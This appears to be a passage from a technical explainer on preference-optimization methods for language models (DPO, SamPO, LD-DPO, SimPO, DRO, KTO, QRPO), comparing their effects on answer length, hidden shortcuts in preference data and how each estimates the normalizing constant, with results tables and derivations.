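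This removes the average effect of length on the judge, but not the effect of traits that often accompany length, such as formatting or a confident tone. It also doesn't show whether an answer was long enough to be useful. In one test by Lu and colleagues, who developed SamPO, a Pythia model trained with SimPO on the dialogue data wrote answers of only 15 tokens on average. Where the preferred response in the data was "I'll give you the links," the model answered "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred its answers to the starting model's 79% of the time. On the Reddit summaries, where SimPO also produced the shortest answers, its win rate was only 33%. These raw win rates show that a judge's bias can also favor answers that are too short.

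The results also depend on the judge and the test setup, so only comparisons within one study are informative. Llama 3 8B Instruct without further training had a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% in Lu and colleagues' tests, 33.6% in Huang and colleagues' tests and 38.3% in tests by Liu and colleagues, who developed LD-DPO.

### SamPO, LD-DPO and SimPO in practice

SamPO samples equally many tokens from each answer, LD-DPO discounts the longer answer's extra tokens, and SimPO averages log-probabilities without a reference model. Two 2024 studies trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with several of these methods and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2:

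| Training | Lu and colleagues, length-controlled win rate | Average tokens | Liu and colleagues, length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 421 | 38.3% | 326 |
| DPO | 23.2% | 422 | 40.2% | 393 |
| R-DPO | 27.4% | 377 | 41.1% | 318 |
| SimPO | 31.3% | 375 | 39.1% | 374 |
| SamPO | 32.0% | 375 | 40.8% | 368 |
| LD-DPO | not tested | not tested | 44.0% | 308 |

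Every correction shortened the answers relative to DPO. In each study, the team's own method had the highest win rate. DPO lengthened the answers by a fifth in Liu and colleagues' study and left them unchanged in Lu and colleagues' study, although both teams started from the same model and used the same dataset. Lu and colleagues attribute the stable length to the model's extensive earlier training, but that can't explain why the answers grew in the other study. Differences in training settings seem a more likely cause.

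SamPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO with Tülu 2 13B, and its answers were shorter. DPO raised the model's average answer length from 262 to 372 tokens and had a win rate of 15.0%. SamPO's answers averaged 339 tokens, and its win rate was 17.6%. Averaging the log-ratios instead of sampling tokens cut the answers to 283 tokens, but the win rate was only 14.5%.

Lu and colleagues also had people rate a model based on Qwen 1.5 72B on reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role play. The raters found 70.0% of its answers acceptable before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. SamPO does not always produce shorter answers than DPO, though. On the Reddit summaries, its outputs averaged 70 tokens, compared with 54 for DPO.

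Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO on base and chat versions of three models. LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in all six cases, and its answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's. However, Liu and colleagues tried ten values of LD-DPO's discount α, while R-DPO and SimPO each had a fixed setting.

The best α for the chat models ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 produced most of the reduction in length. Lowering it further hurt quality, so the later tokens must contain some useful information about which answer is better.

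SimPO's results varied much more from study to study. With Tülu 2 13B, Lu and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 7.8% for SimPO, about half of DPO's, and its accuracy on grade-school math problems was 29.6%, compared with 43.4% for DPO. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own answers, using settings from SimPO's developers, and found that SimPO scored 56.8% and DPO 49.0%. Because SimPO changes several parts of the loss at once, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of dividing by length.

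### Two newer tests of length normalization

Two 2026 studies come closer to isolating it, and they disagree. Huang and colleagues added length normalization to AttentionPO, their method that weights tokens by attention, and tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Besides AlpacaEval, they used MT-Bench, in which a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares answers to difficult prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model.

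| Version of AttentionPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without length normalization | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| With length normalization | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.79 | 44.6% |

Normalization improved only the length-controlled win rate. Anyone who looked at that column alone would conclude that it helped.

One possible reason normalization helped so little is that the training data had no overall bias toward long answers to correct. The chosen responses averaged 357 tokens and the rejected ones 366. Some of the decline could also come from an imperfect choice of beta, which needs to be larger with normalization.

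Khorasani and colleagues found that averaging helped, especially in combination with the scale they learn for each prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people also rated how strongly they preferred one answer. Four of their versions use a margin that grows with this strength and differ in whether they average the log-ratios and whether they learn the scale. These are their win rates against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, with a separate reward model as the judge:

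| | Summed log-ratios | Averaged log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for all prompts | 54.8% | 56.6% |
| Learned scale for each prompt | 55.8% | 65.3% |

With the learned scale, averaging also made the answers about 5% shorter, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain the higher win rate. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate was 21.6% for averaging with the learned scale, 17.8% for averaging alone, and 16.4% for DPO. SimPO did better than DPO on HelpSteer3 but slightly worse on AlpacaEval, with 15.3%.

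These results come from one training run per method. The policies could write at most 512 tokens per answer, which limited how much the lengths could grow.

### Biased labels or a summed loss?

Models can become wordier even when the reward is not a sum over tokens. Park and colleagues note that this also happens to models trained with RLHF, where a reward model gives each answer a single score.

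Even under a loss that works exactly as derived, a small bias in the labels can have a large effect. Suppose each extra token raises the reward by a small amount c, and the lengths of answers to one prompt have variance v. Labels that follow this reward make chosen responses about cv tokens longer than rejected ones on average. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(c|y|/β), which raises the average length by about cv/β tokens. Therefore

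$$\text{growth in average length}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{average chosen length}-\text{average rejected length}}{\beta}$$

With a beta of 0.1, the gap of 3.9 tokens in the dialogue data becomes 39 tokens, or half the length of an average reply. With a beta of 0.05, it becomes 78 tokens, which doubles the length. The approximation is rough for changes this large, but it matches the finding that smaller betas lead to longer answers.

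It also fits the weak correlation between implicit reward and length in the training data. Lengths there have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, which implies a c of about 0.0007. A reply one standard deviation longer would then gain only 0.05 in reward.

The results for R-DPO fit this explanation less well. Its penalty of 0.01 per token is about 14 times this estimate of c, so the optimal policy should have written much shorter answers than the starting model, but the penalized model's answers were still slightly longer. The estimate of c would be higher if lengths varied less within a prompt than across the dataset, but it would reach 0.01 only if the standard deviation within a prompt were about 20 tokens. More likely, training ended far from the optimum, or something in the training process lengthens answers regardless of the labels.

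Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by selecting pairs by length. They took two subsets of about 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one where the chosen response was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each subset and on the full dataset, then averaged its scores on five benchmarks. Before preference training, the model averaged 49.7.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
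|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Training with DPO on data with shorter chosen responses lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO scored 33.9. Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO underestimates the reward of short chosen responses because it sums over tokens.

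The labels could also explain the collapse. In this subset, length alone predicts every label, so a loss that works as intended can train the model to treat shorter answers as always better. A model that answers too briefly would do badly on the benchmarks. SamPO's equal samples make this pattern harder to learn. The answer lengths of the trained models would help test this explanation, but Lu and colleagues report only benchmark scores for these subsets.

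Their explanation also predicts that DPO should suffer when the chosen responses are always longer, but DPO did as well as SamPO on such data. A cleaner test would use pairs whose two responses are exactly equal in length, so that length cannot predict the label and averaging only rescales beta.

Liu and colleagues attribute length bias mainly to long chosen responses. They tested this explanation by applying LD-DPO's discount to only one side of each pair. Discounting only long chosen responses reduced the average length of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers from 393 to 352 tokens, and discounting only long rejected responses reduced it to 351.

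That is surprising, because this discount weakens the push against long responses. A possible reason is that the discount slows the growth of the margin when training makes the rejected tokens less likely, so pairs in which the shorter answer won keep a higher weight for longer. Both discounts together cut the average length to 308 tokens.

### Shortcuts that remain after normalization

If the data contain a shortcut related to length, dividing by length may not remove it. The loss can still make phrases typical of long answers more likely, such as an opening that promises a detailed list, and the model then tends to write a long answer.

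In 2026, the strongest evidence for such shortcuts came from datasets in which one model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response, as in the recipe used for Olmo 3. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained several models on such data with length-normalized DPO. They calculate how well a single feature, such as bullet points, predicts the label:

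$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Here p_c and p_r are the shares of the larger and smaller models' responses that have the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing which answer came from the larger model from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time, whether or not they improve the answers. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this bias.

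They kept the prompts of an existing dataset, whose answers came from several models and a judge, and had pairs of models write new answers. The differences in length were often large:

| Source of chosen responses | Source of rejected responses | Chosen response longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, ranked by a judge | Same models | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
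| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

The original dataset raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The datasets with a single pair of generators lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Training on OLMo pairs also gave disappointing results even though their chosen and rejected responses had nearly the same typical length, so length can't be the only shortcut.

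Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses to math problems using only style features, such as bold text and hash signs. It scored 83% with one pair of generators and 100% with another, while guessing would score 50%.

Using nine generators without a judge raised the average benchmark gain for three of four trained models. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. Differences in answer quality may have contributed, because the method for choosing which model's response to prefer also changed. These experiments measured benchmark performance, so they are stronger evidence that models learn shortcuts from biased data than that such data make answers longer.

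### A length penalty that produced overconfidence

Removing one shortcut can lead a model to rely on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrated it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a separate reward model and subtracted a penalty λ for every 100 tokens. These are averages over four training runs for each value of λ:

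| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

A value of 0.5 on the third measure would mean that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at their initial levels, so the penalty caused the shift. One likely reason is that hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it. However, accuracy on open questions might have fallen simply because shorter answers leave less room to work toward the right one.

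Lamparth and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple model in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features of the reference model's answers follow a joint normal distribution. If length has a weight of a in the reward, removing it changes the average of another feature j by

$$\Delta_j=-\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length},\,j)$$

If longer answers from the reference model tend to be less confident, removing the reward for length raises average confidence, even though the correction leaves the weight on confidence unchanged. For example, if a and beta are both 1 and the covariance between length and confidence is −0.5, average confidence rises by 0.5 on the feature's scale.

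The formula describes the optimal policy under a drift penalty, so it applies to any algorithm that reaches this optimum. R-DPO's loss comes from the same kind of change to the reward, with a fixed deduction per token, so the formula applies to it to the extent that training gets close to the optimum. Park and colleagues' results suggest that training may not get very close. SamPO, LD-DPO and length normalization change how the loss scores an answer instead of subtracting a fixed feature from the reward, so the formula does not directly predict their side effects. The size of the effect in DPO remains unclear because the training experiment used reinforcement learning.

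Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no evaluation on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect the problem. They construct four reference models for which all measurements on that set are identical, even if the evaluator knows the true rewards. Yet the same correction succeeds cleanly with the first model, improves quality but shifts another bias with the second, shifts a bias and lowers quality with the third, and overcorrects with the fourth. An evaluator can tell these outcomes apart by comparing answers from the policies trained with and without the correction, measuring both their quality and other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues state that this result extends to DPO.

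Measurements of length bias can be misleading when they pool prompts. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, the correlation became negative for the four strongest reward models, and for three of them it was larger in magnitude than before the correction. Pooling hid this because it mixes differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts, including shifts in reward that depend only on the prompt.

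A survey of 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning found none with enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. In five of the papers, including Park and colleagues', answer quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured an improvement in the trained models' answers but did not check a stated set of other features that might have changed. The remaining 13 did not measure how quality changed after training.

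None of the papers measured the confidence of the trained models. Length-controlled AlpacaEval also estimates quality without tracking features such as confidence or sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each correction with two or more reference models.

Sycophancy is included because it can be linked to brevity. The team examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic responses, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

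## Training on single answers, where the constant must be supplied

Much of the feedback that developers could train on contains no comparison. A user reads one reply and clicks thumbs up, or a program runs one solution and counts the tests it passes. Each training example is then a prompt x, an answer y and a rating r, with no second answer to cancel the constant. If s(x, y) is the log-ratio, the optimal policy satisfies

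$$\beta\,s^*(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

and the most direct training method penalizes the squared difference between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big(r(x,y)-C(x)-\beta\,s_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here C(x) is whatever the method uses in place of β log Z(x). If C(x) is too high, the loss pushes the probabilities of the prompt's rated answers below their optimal values, and if C(x) is too low, it pushes them above those values.

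The damage depends on how many of the possible answers have ratings. In the example of the birthday toast and the burn advice, β log Z(x) is 1.434 for the first prompt and 0.325 for the second. Suppose a method uses their average, 0.879, for both:

| | Probability of the charming toast | Probability of the sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Averaged constant, both answers rated equally often | 0.82 | 0.99 |
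| Averaged constant, only the better answer rated | 1.00 | 0.56 |

When both answers have ratings, the policy can't hit both targets because its probabilities must sum to 1, and this limits the error. When only the sound advice has a rating, nothing stops the policy from fitting the wrong target, and it gives dangerous advice 44% of the time. Real prompts are more like the last row, because the few rated answers are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

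### DRO learns the constant

Direct reward optimization (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the constant from the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\big(r(x,y)-V_\varphi(x)-\beta\,s_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

The correct V is the value of the prompt, β log Z(x). For a fixed policy, the best-fitting V(x) is the average of r − βs over the rated answers to x. If every prompt has only one rated answer, the value network could memorize the ratings and bring the loss to zero without changing the policy. DRO then works only if the network learns what similar prompts have in common.

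In ordinary policy-gradient training, a poor value estimate only adds noise, because subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged. This requires answers sampled from the current policy. DRO trains on a fixed dataset, so a wrong value biases the gradient. Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error. If μ is the distribution that produced the rated answers and π_V the policy trained with a fixed, possibly wrong V, then

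$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right|\le\frac{2}{\beta}\max_{y'}\left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\left(1-\frac{\pi_V(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y'\mid x)}\right)\right|$$

where V^{π_V} is the best-fitting value for that policy. The bound is zero if V equals this value, or if the data have the same distribution as the policy's own answers. It also contains 1/β, so the same error in the value can do more harm when beta is small.

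If each prompt has two rated answers, the loss can fit the difference between their implicit rewards to the difference between their actual rewards, and the value V(x) cancels as it does in DPO. REBEL, an earlier method, uses this loss.

### KTO's reference point

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't fit the reward equation. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Each answer has a label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss is λ − v, where

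$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)&\text{desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-s_\theta(x,y))\big)&\text{undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The coefficients λ_D and λ_U weight desirable and undesirable answers, and λ denotes whichever one applies. In theory, the reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model for the prompt, which is the log-ratio averaged over the policy's own answers.

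This is a different quantity from log Z(x). At the optimum of the penalized objective,

$$\beta s^*(x,y)-\beta z_0=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

The log-ratio and the reference point both omit β log Z(x), so subtracting one from the other cancels the constant and leaves the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward for that prompt. In the example, βz₀ is 0.33 for the toast prompt and 0.60 for the burn prompt, while β log Z(x) is 1.43 and 0.33 respectively, so the two quantities rank the prompts in opposite orders.

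The cancellation requires an exact reference point for each prompt, and sampling answers from the policy during training is slow. KTO therefore pairs each prompt in a batch of m examples with the next example's answer and averages the log-ratios:

$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

One of these pairs might match a request for a birthday toast with advice about burns. The average measures how much training has changed the probability of such off-topic replies, which the policy would almost never write. All prompts in the batch share this average, so it doesn't capture differences between them.

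Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. It rises when negative averages are replaced with zero, and falls when the policy has learned to avoid undesirable answers after any prompt. They argue that human reference points are also biased, because people give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged. *KTO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual for KTO in the TRL library, recommends at least four examples per step, because smaller batches give a poor estimate even when the software accumulates many of them before each update. The library also offers a related loss that omits the estimate, for data whose desirable answers are better than the model's usual output.

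KTO can use a crude estimate of z₀ because its steps always make desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely, whatever the estimate. The estimate affects only the weight of each step, which is proportional to σ(1 − σ) and largest for answers at the reference point. With a beta of 0.1, an error of 10 in z₀ shrinks the step for an answer at that point to about four fifths of its correct size, and an error of 50 shrinks it to about 1/38. With the squared loss, a wrong constant can make a step lower an answer's probability when it should raise it.

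Even with a perfect reference point, KTO would not reach the optimum of the penalized objective. Ethayarajh and colleagues analyze a prompt with two answers where a majority prefers the first. With equal coefficients, the optimal KTO policy always gives the majority's answer, however small the majority. They also prove that shifting the rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt can change how much people value the answers while leaving preferences and the optimal policy unchanged. This result requires a reference point that stays fixed when the rewards shift, but an average over answers to the same prompt would shift with them.

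### Reward partitioning sums over the rated answers

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, keep DRO's squared loss but calculate the constant from the ratings instead of training a second network:

$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{rated answers to }x}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}$$

This estimate of β log Z(x) leaves out nearly all of the terms in the sum that defines Z(x). Since all the terms are positive, the estimate is always too low. It is far too low for long answers, because each rated answer has a tiny probability under the reference model.

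The loss assigns answer i a target probability of π_ref(y_i|x) exp(r_i/β) divided by the partial sum, so the targets add up to 1 over the rated answers alone. The odds between any two rated answers are correct, but a policy that matched these targets would never write any other answer. If a prompt has only one rated answer, the sum has one term, so the reward cancels and the target probability is 1 whatever the rating. A policy trained only on the dangerous burn advice, with its reward of −3, would learn to give that advice every time.

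Having two rated answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose beta is 1, a good answer has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −110, and a bad answer has a reward of −1 and a reference log-probability of −100, perhaps because it is shorter. Normalizing over these two answers gives the bad one a target probability of 0.9997 and the good one 0.0003. Even the good answer's target is e¹⁰² times its reference probability, so training makes both answers vastly more likely, much as supervised fine-tuning would.

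If the rated answers were sampled from the reference model, the plain average of exp(r/β) would be a valid estimate, because the sampling already accounts for π_ref. With one answer, that average gives a target log-ratio of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the answer but isn't harmed by it. Faye and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on having diverse, high-quality answers for each prompt, but they did not test how the number of answers affects the results.

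The reward partitioning experiments trained three sizes of Flan-T5 (77 million to 2.85 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback. Reward partitioning beat DRO in 83% to 85% of comparisons judged by a Mistral model and 65% to 75% of those judged by a Llama model. It was not compared with DPO. If the software follows the printed formula, these wins don't show that the constant was accurate, because imitating the rated answers could by itself improve small models. The comparison with KTO also favors reward partitioning, because beta was set to 1 for every method, while Richemond and colleagues found that KTO did better with a beta of 5.

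### QRPO changes the reward until the constant is known

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating the constant altogether. Their starting point is that Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, depends only on how the rewards of those answers are distributed. Anyone who knows this distribution can calculate Z(x) without summing over answers. Their method, QRPO, therefore replaces the reward with one whose distribution is always the same, the answer's quantile:

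$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big]$$

An answer that is at least as good as 90% of the reference model's answers has a q of 0.9. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are uniform on [0, 1], because the share of answers with a quantile of at most 0.3 is 30%, and likewise for any other number. The average of exp(q/β) is then an ordinary integral:

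$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\Big[\beta e^{t/\beta}\Big]_0^1=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

The prompt doesn't appear in the result. For a beta of 0.1, Z is 0.1 × (22,026 − 1), or about 2,203, its logarithm is 7.70, and β log Z is 0.77. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\big(q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\,s_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

and these are its targets for a beta of 0.1:

| Quantile | Target implicit reward | Target change in probability |
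|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 10 times as likely |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 3.7 times as likely |
| 0.77 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | one fifteenth as likely |

The constant sets the threshold above which an answer should become more likely. With a beta of 0.1, only the top 23% of the reference model's answers pass it, and with a beta of 0.01, only the top 5% do. Without the constant, every target would be zero or positive, and at a beta of 0.1, training would push 77% of these answers in the wrong direction.

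### What a quantile leaves out

A quantile doesn't measure how good a prompt's answers are in absolute terms. If every answer the reference model gives about burns is dangerous, the least dangerous one still has a quantile of 1 and should become ten times as likely. Losing the absolute level shifts rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so it does not by itself change the optimal policy. At QRPO's optimum, every implicit reward is missing the same constant, so the residual term is zero and implicit rewards can be compared across prompts. Because the absolute level is lost, such a comparison shows only how each answer ranks among the reference model's answers to its own prompt.

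The transformation also discards the spacing between rewards, and this does change the optimal policy. Answers to two different prompts can have the same quantile even if one narrowly beats its prompt's median and the other beats it by a wide margin. Matrenok and colleagues show that developers can apply a further function f to the quantile and still calculate the constant, which is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1. For example, if f is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the rewards follow a bell curve again. But f is the same for all prompts unless the developer knows each prompt's reward distribution. When the policy becomes much better than the reference model, nearly all of its answers also have quantiles close to 1, so Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference model between rounds of training.

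The exact formula also needs rewards with many possible values. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, a good answer has a quantile of 1 and a bad one has a quantile equal to the share of bad answers. For a beta of 0.1, β log Z is 0.93 if half of the reference model's answers are good and 0.99 if 1% are. So the constant depends on the prompt again, and QRPO has to estimate it from the observed frequencies.

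### How many reference samples

QRPO still has to estimate the quantile before training, by sampling n answers from the reference model and finding the fraction that are no better than the rated one. If the true quantile is q, the standard error of this estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n). For q = 0.9, that is 0.09 with ten samples and 0.3 with one.

Matrenok and colleagues compare this with estimating Z(x) directly for the original reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ, the standard error for a large number of samples is

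$$\operatorname{sd}\big(\beta\log\hat Z(x)\big)\approx\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e^{\rho^2/\beta^2}-1}$$

When ρ is 1 and beta is 0.1, a usable estimate of log Z(x) takes more than 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt, because extremely rare, excellent answers dominate the sum. This case is severe, since the optimal policy's average reward would be ten standard deviations above the reference model's, far beyond what training could reach. When ρ equals beta, 100 samples are enough to estimate log Z(x) to within about 0.13.

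With only one reference answer, the estimated quantile is 1 if the rated answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise. The label therefore comes from comparing two answers to one prompt, as in DPO, but only the rated answer enters the loss. The average of these labels still equals the true quantile, and a squared loss fits averages, which may be why so few reference answers can suffice.

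### Comparisons with DPO

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO but not with DPO. In their tests on UltraFeedback, a PaLM 2 judge preferred DRO to KTO 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and 57.5% of the time with a three-billion-parameter one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single answers, labeling the chosen ones desirable and the rejected ones undesirable. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO for models from one billion to 30 billion parameters. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and significantly better at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On Mistral 7B, KTO trained with only one answer per prompt had a win rate of 63.1% against the dataset's answers. DPO trained on full pairs had a win rate of 60.0%, and the difference was within the margin of error. Matrenok and colleagues report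 that Meng and colleagues found KTO weaker than both DPO and SimPO.

QRPO had the most thorough comparison, with 225 models trained per method and the same reward model supplying scores or preference labels for every method. The first four columns are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last is the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
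|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

QRPO matched or beat DPO in every column, but its raw win rates with Mistral were two to three points lower than DPO's. The exact constant can't explain QRPO's lead over REBEL, because the constant cancels in REBEL. The lead could come from the quantiles or from giving each answer its own target. Training REBEL on quantiles would help separate the two.

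### Length bias with numerical rewards

Matrenok and colleagues also checked the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air for length bias. They plotted each answer's length, relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt, against its implicit reward. Measuring length this way avoids some of the problems with pooled lengths. For DPO, longer answers had higher implicit rewards. SimPO shortened the answers overall but showed as strong a trend as DPO. QRPO and REBEL showed little or no trend.

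Their explanation is that the reward model, ArmoRM, was trained to resist length bias, and that some of this correction is lost when its scores are turned into preference labels. REBEL's result supports the idea that numerical scores matter, and suggests that the exact constant does not, since REBEL does not use one. But all four methods used the same reward model, so the labels for DPO and SimPO should not have favored long answers much either. The difference may lie in how each loss uses a label. DPO keeps widening the gap between two answers even if their scores are nearly equal, while the two losses that use numerical scores stop at a target.

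### Training with a worse constant

None of these teams added errors of known size to the constant, but several ablations come close. Richemond and colleagues replaced DRO's prompt-dependent values with a single number per batch. In shortened training runs, this lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%, and the full version won 54.9% of direct comparisons between the two. A variant without a value network, which in effect fits one constant per batch, also beat the starting model but did worse than full DRO. Raising the value network's learning rate fiftyfold increased the win rate only from 76.8% to 79.1%. Sharing one network between the policy and the value lowered the win rate to 55.5%, presumably because it interfered with the policy itself.

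For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point and, separately, changed the shape of the loss. They trained a Mistral 7B derivative on UltraFeedback and tested it on grade-school math (GSM8K) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
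| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's log-sigmoid shape | 42.5 | 43.2 |

Removing the reference point lowered KTO's scores by about four points on each test, but KTO still did better than DPO. Changing the shape of the value function lowered the scores two to three times as much. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the reference point to zero if the model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable answers, because the estimate then quickly approaches zero.

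In QRPO, the number of reference samples affects how accurate the target is, but the constant is exact regardless. When the training answers came from a stronger model, one to three samples worked nearly as well as more, because most of these answers beat the reference model's. The main results used one sample for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. When the training answers came from the reference model, performance rose steadily with more samples, and runs with a beta of 0.003 needed many samples to approach the best results.

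In these experiments, using a crude constant lowered scores by a few points but did not make training collapse. The drop may be larger at the small betas common in DPO. DRO's main tests used a beta of 1 and rewards scaled to a variance of 1, so an error of 0.5 in the value shifted the target log-ratio by only 0.5. With a beta of 0.1, the same error shifts it by 5, which changes the target probability by a factor of about 150. DRO's win rate did fall from 78.9% to 70.5% when Richemond and colleagues lowered beta to 0.1, although the weaker penalty on drift could have caused this by itself.

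## Where probability goes when a pair covers few possible answers

Training on pairs avoids having to supply a constant, but each pair covers only two of the vast number of answers a model could write. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. If training divides both answers' probabilities by ten and moves the lost probability to other answers, the loss stays the same.

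Training often lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

### Two policies with the same loss

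*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* uses an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.4 to A and 0.3 each to B and C. The only training pair prefers B to A, so C never appears in the data. If the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B and C, and beta is 1, the optimal policy assigns a probability of 0.20 to A and 0.40 each to B and C.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty for drift covers only the answers in the dataset. For those answers, the optimum satisfies

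$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)-\beta$$

where λ(x) is the highest reward among the unseen answers, provided that no answer in the data has a higher one. Both λ(x) and beta are the same for A and B, so they cancel just as beta log Z(x) does.

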